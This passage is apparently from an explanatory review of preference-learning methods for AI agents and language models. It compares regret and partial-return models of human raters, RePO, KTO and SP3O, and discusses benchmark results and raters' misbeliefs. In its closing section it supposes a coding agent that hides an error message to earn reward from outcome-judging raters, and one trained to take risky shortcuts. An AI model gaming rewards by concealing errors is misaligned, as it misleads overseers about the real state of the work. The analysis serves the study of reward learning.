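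Their method therefore labels each segment with the policy μ that produced it, and uses the definition of regret that Kim and colleagues later adopted, V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a). In the earlier example, the risky action leads to a choice between gaining 10 and losing 10, and the agent makes the losing choice 60% of the time. The risky action had no regret under the original definition. Under the new one, its regret is 10 − (−2) = 12 and the safe action's is 10, so the model now predicts that raters will prefer the safe action.

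Cho and colleagues report that their method improved learning from existing data on simulated robot tasks and also worked when agents collected new data during training.

### A regret method for language models

Kim and colleagues adapted this idea to language models as Regret-based Preference Optimization, or RePO. Their starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward function. DPO scores a response by how much more likely it has become since training began. RePO subtracts a second term:

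score = α Σ log(π(oₜ) / π_ref(oₜ)) − α D(μ, π)

Here oₜ is a step of the response, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, and μ is the model that wrote the response. D measures how far μ's later behaviour departs from π's. The predicted preference is again the logistic function of the difference between two scores.

Calculating D exactly requires generating many continuations, so Kim and colleagues estimate it from the rest of the response. A simpler version of RePO doesn't need access to μ because it treats the response as the only one its writer could have produced.

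They tested RePO on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often another AI model prefers the responses to those of a reference model, while GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 1.7 billion | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
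| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO in every row, sometimes by a wide margin. The mathematics results are less impressive than they look, because Kim and colleagues tuned the settings only for RePO, whose learning rate was ten times that of the other methods. The larger model scored 61.2% on MATH before this training and DPO lowered its score, which suggests DPO's settings were poor. Elsewhere in the paper, a DPO-trained model of the same size scores 63.7%, which would reduce RePO's lead from about 9 points to 2.

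KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, does about as well as RePO without using regret. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory in 2024. It learns from responses labelled good or bad, and treats each one as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. When Kim and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests with five random seeds, KTO scored higher than RePO on MATH at both model sizes, but RePO scored higher with the smaller model on Minerva, a harder set of problems.

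### Do these results tell us how people judge?

These benchmark results test neither prospect theory nor regret. A high score does not confirm the psychology behind a method, and here methods based on each idea scored well. Kim and colleagues set KTO to give gains and losses equal weight, so their version did not include loss aversion, one of prospect theory's best-known features.

No human rater supplied the training labels either. For the general tasks, GPT-5-mini graded responses from four language models, and the top-graded response counted as preferred to one of the others. For mathematics, a program labelled correct answers as preferred to incorrect ones. RePO also outperformed DPO when trained on the mathematics labels, so its advantage there cannot come from describing human judgement better. It may come from the extra term, the settings or both.

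Kim and colleagues' argument about people therefore depends on the psychology they cite. Two of the three works date from the 1980s and the third is a 2016 review of counterfactual thinking, so none could include evidence from people rating the output of today's language models. Such research can make it plausible that raters think about alternatives, but it does not show that they compare a response with the best possible policy or estimate how the response's author would usually continue.

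The earlier findings on near misses, failures to act and rejected gambles suggest that people often make comparisons that RePO's score leaves out. Researchers could test this directly by asking people to compare responses and then checking which model best predicts answers not used to fit the models, as Knox and colleagues did with the delivery game.

### A method between the two models

*SP3O* also trains a policy without a reward function, and its raters only have to guess how well the agent they are watching would continue. Several raters compare each pair of segments, and the method estimates the gap between the two segments' scores from the share who prefer the first. The size of the gap determines how strongly training favours the actions in the better segment.

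The length of the segments matters because raters' guesses about the future can be wrong. If raters watch N steps in total, divided into segments of L steps, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

where ν is the largest possible error in a rater's guess. Longer segments reduce the second term, because the guess concerns a more distant future. They increase the first, because raters get through fewer segments in the same time. In one simulated robot task, the best length rose as N did, as the formula implies.

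On three such tasks, the method beat its rivals at the longest time horizon for at least one segment length. It also beat a version of DPO at making a language model less toxic. But simulated raters gave all the answers, and none of them had to guess. In the robot tasks, a program used the rewards the agent went on to collect. In the toxicity task, another program compared individual sentences and ignored what came next, so its answers did not follow the paper's model of raters. These tests support the algorithm, but they don't show that people can make the estimates it relies on.

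### When raters misjudge the agent

Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters with mistaken beliefs about an agent's ability. The agent had to cross a grid of 49 squares to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, and made random moves a fixed share of the time. The simulated raters compared its attempts while assuming some share of random moves, which could be wrong, and contrastive preference learning trained the agent on their answers. The table gives its average return:

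| Raters' assumption | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never moves at random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| The true share of random moves | 7.92 | 1.47 | −3.70 | −7.36 |

When 30% or 50% of the agent's moves were random, raters who believed it was perfect trained it to walk close to the cliff, and it often fell off. Correct beliefs raised its return by 0.4 and 1.1 points respectively, which is small compared with the harm done by the random moves. When 10% of its moves were random, the agent did better with raters who wrongly believed it was perfect, which the theory does not explain.

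Underestimating a capable agent did much more harm. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 when raters knew this, but only 3.49 when they assumed 10% random moves and 1.71 when they assumed 30%. Raters who underestimated the agent steered it away from short routes it could have taken safely.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. The examples should be representative, because showing only successes or only failures would bias the raters' answers. Their simulation also suggests that developers should keep the examples up to date, because raters who remember an early, clumsy version of an agent may give feedback that holds back a later, reliable one.

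### Where the models should diverge

The choice of model matters most when an agent works through many steps and raters see only some of them. Suppose one coding agent spends the first part of a task finding the cause of a bug, while another quickly hides the error message. If only visible results earn reward, the second has the higher partial return. Under the regret model, raters prefer the first, but only if they can tell that the investigation was worthwhile. In a task that would take an expert a day, many raters will not know what the best next step was.

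The versions of regret differ in how they treat unfinished work. Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct mathematical solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse than the originals. Adding about 30,000 of these pairs to the training data raised the smaller model's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 77.7% with DPO, but barely changed it with RePO (80.5% before and 80.3% after). They conclude that RePO already includes a human tendency to mark down incomplete reasoning.

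These labels also came from a rule. The original regret model predicts no such tendency, because an unfinished solution has no regret if every line so far is right, just like a finished one. A rater who prefers the finished solution may doubt that the writer would have completed the other, which fits the version of regret in RePO. Or the rater may value having the answer, which fits partial return. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some raters that the writer always finishes correctly. If they still preferred the finished solution, doubt about the writer could not be the reason.

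Chance results are the most serious problem, because raters who judge by results can teach an agent to take bad risks. Suppose a shortcut saves a coding agent one minute 95% of the time and delays it by an hour the other 5%. On average the shortcut loses about two minutes, so the careful route is better. Raters who see what happened and favour the faster run will prefer the shortcut in 95% of comparisons. Contrastive preference learning, with α set to 1 and only these two actions to choose from, would train the agent to take the shortcut 95% of the time. If raters judged by regret, measured in minutes, they would prefer the shortcut only about 11% of the time.

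Developers could in principle use a reward function that distinguishes the two results to learn that the rare loss is far larger than the usual gain. But they would have to estimate the size of the loss from how often raters mistakenly prefer losing an hour, which would almost never happen. More comparisons of the same kind would not solve this. Developers could instead ask raters to judge the decision to take the shortcut before seeing the result.
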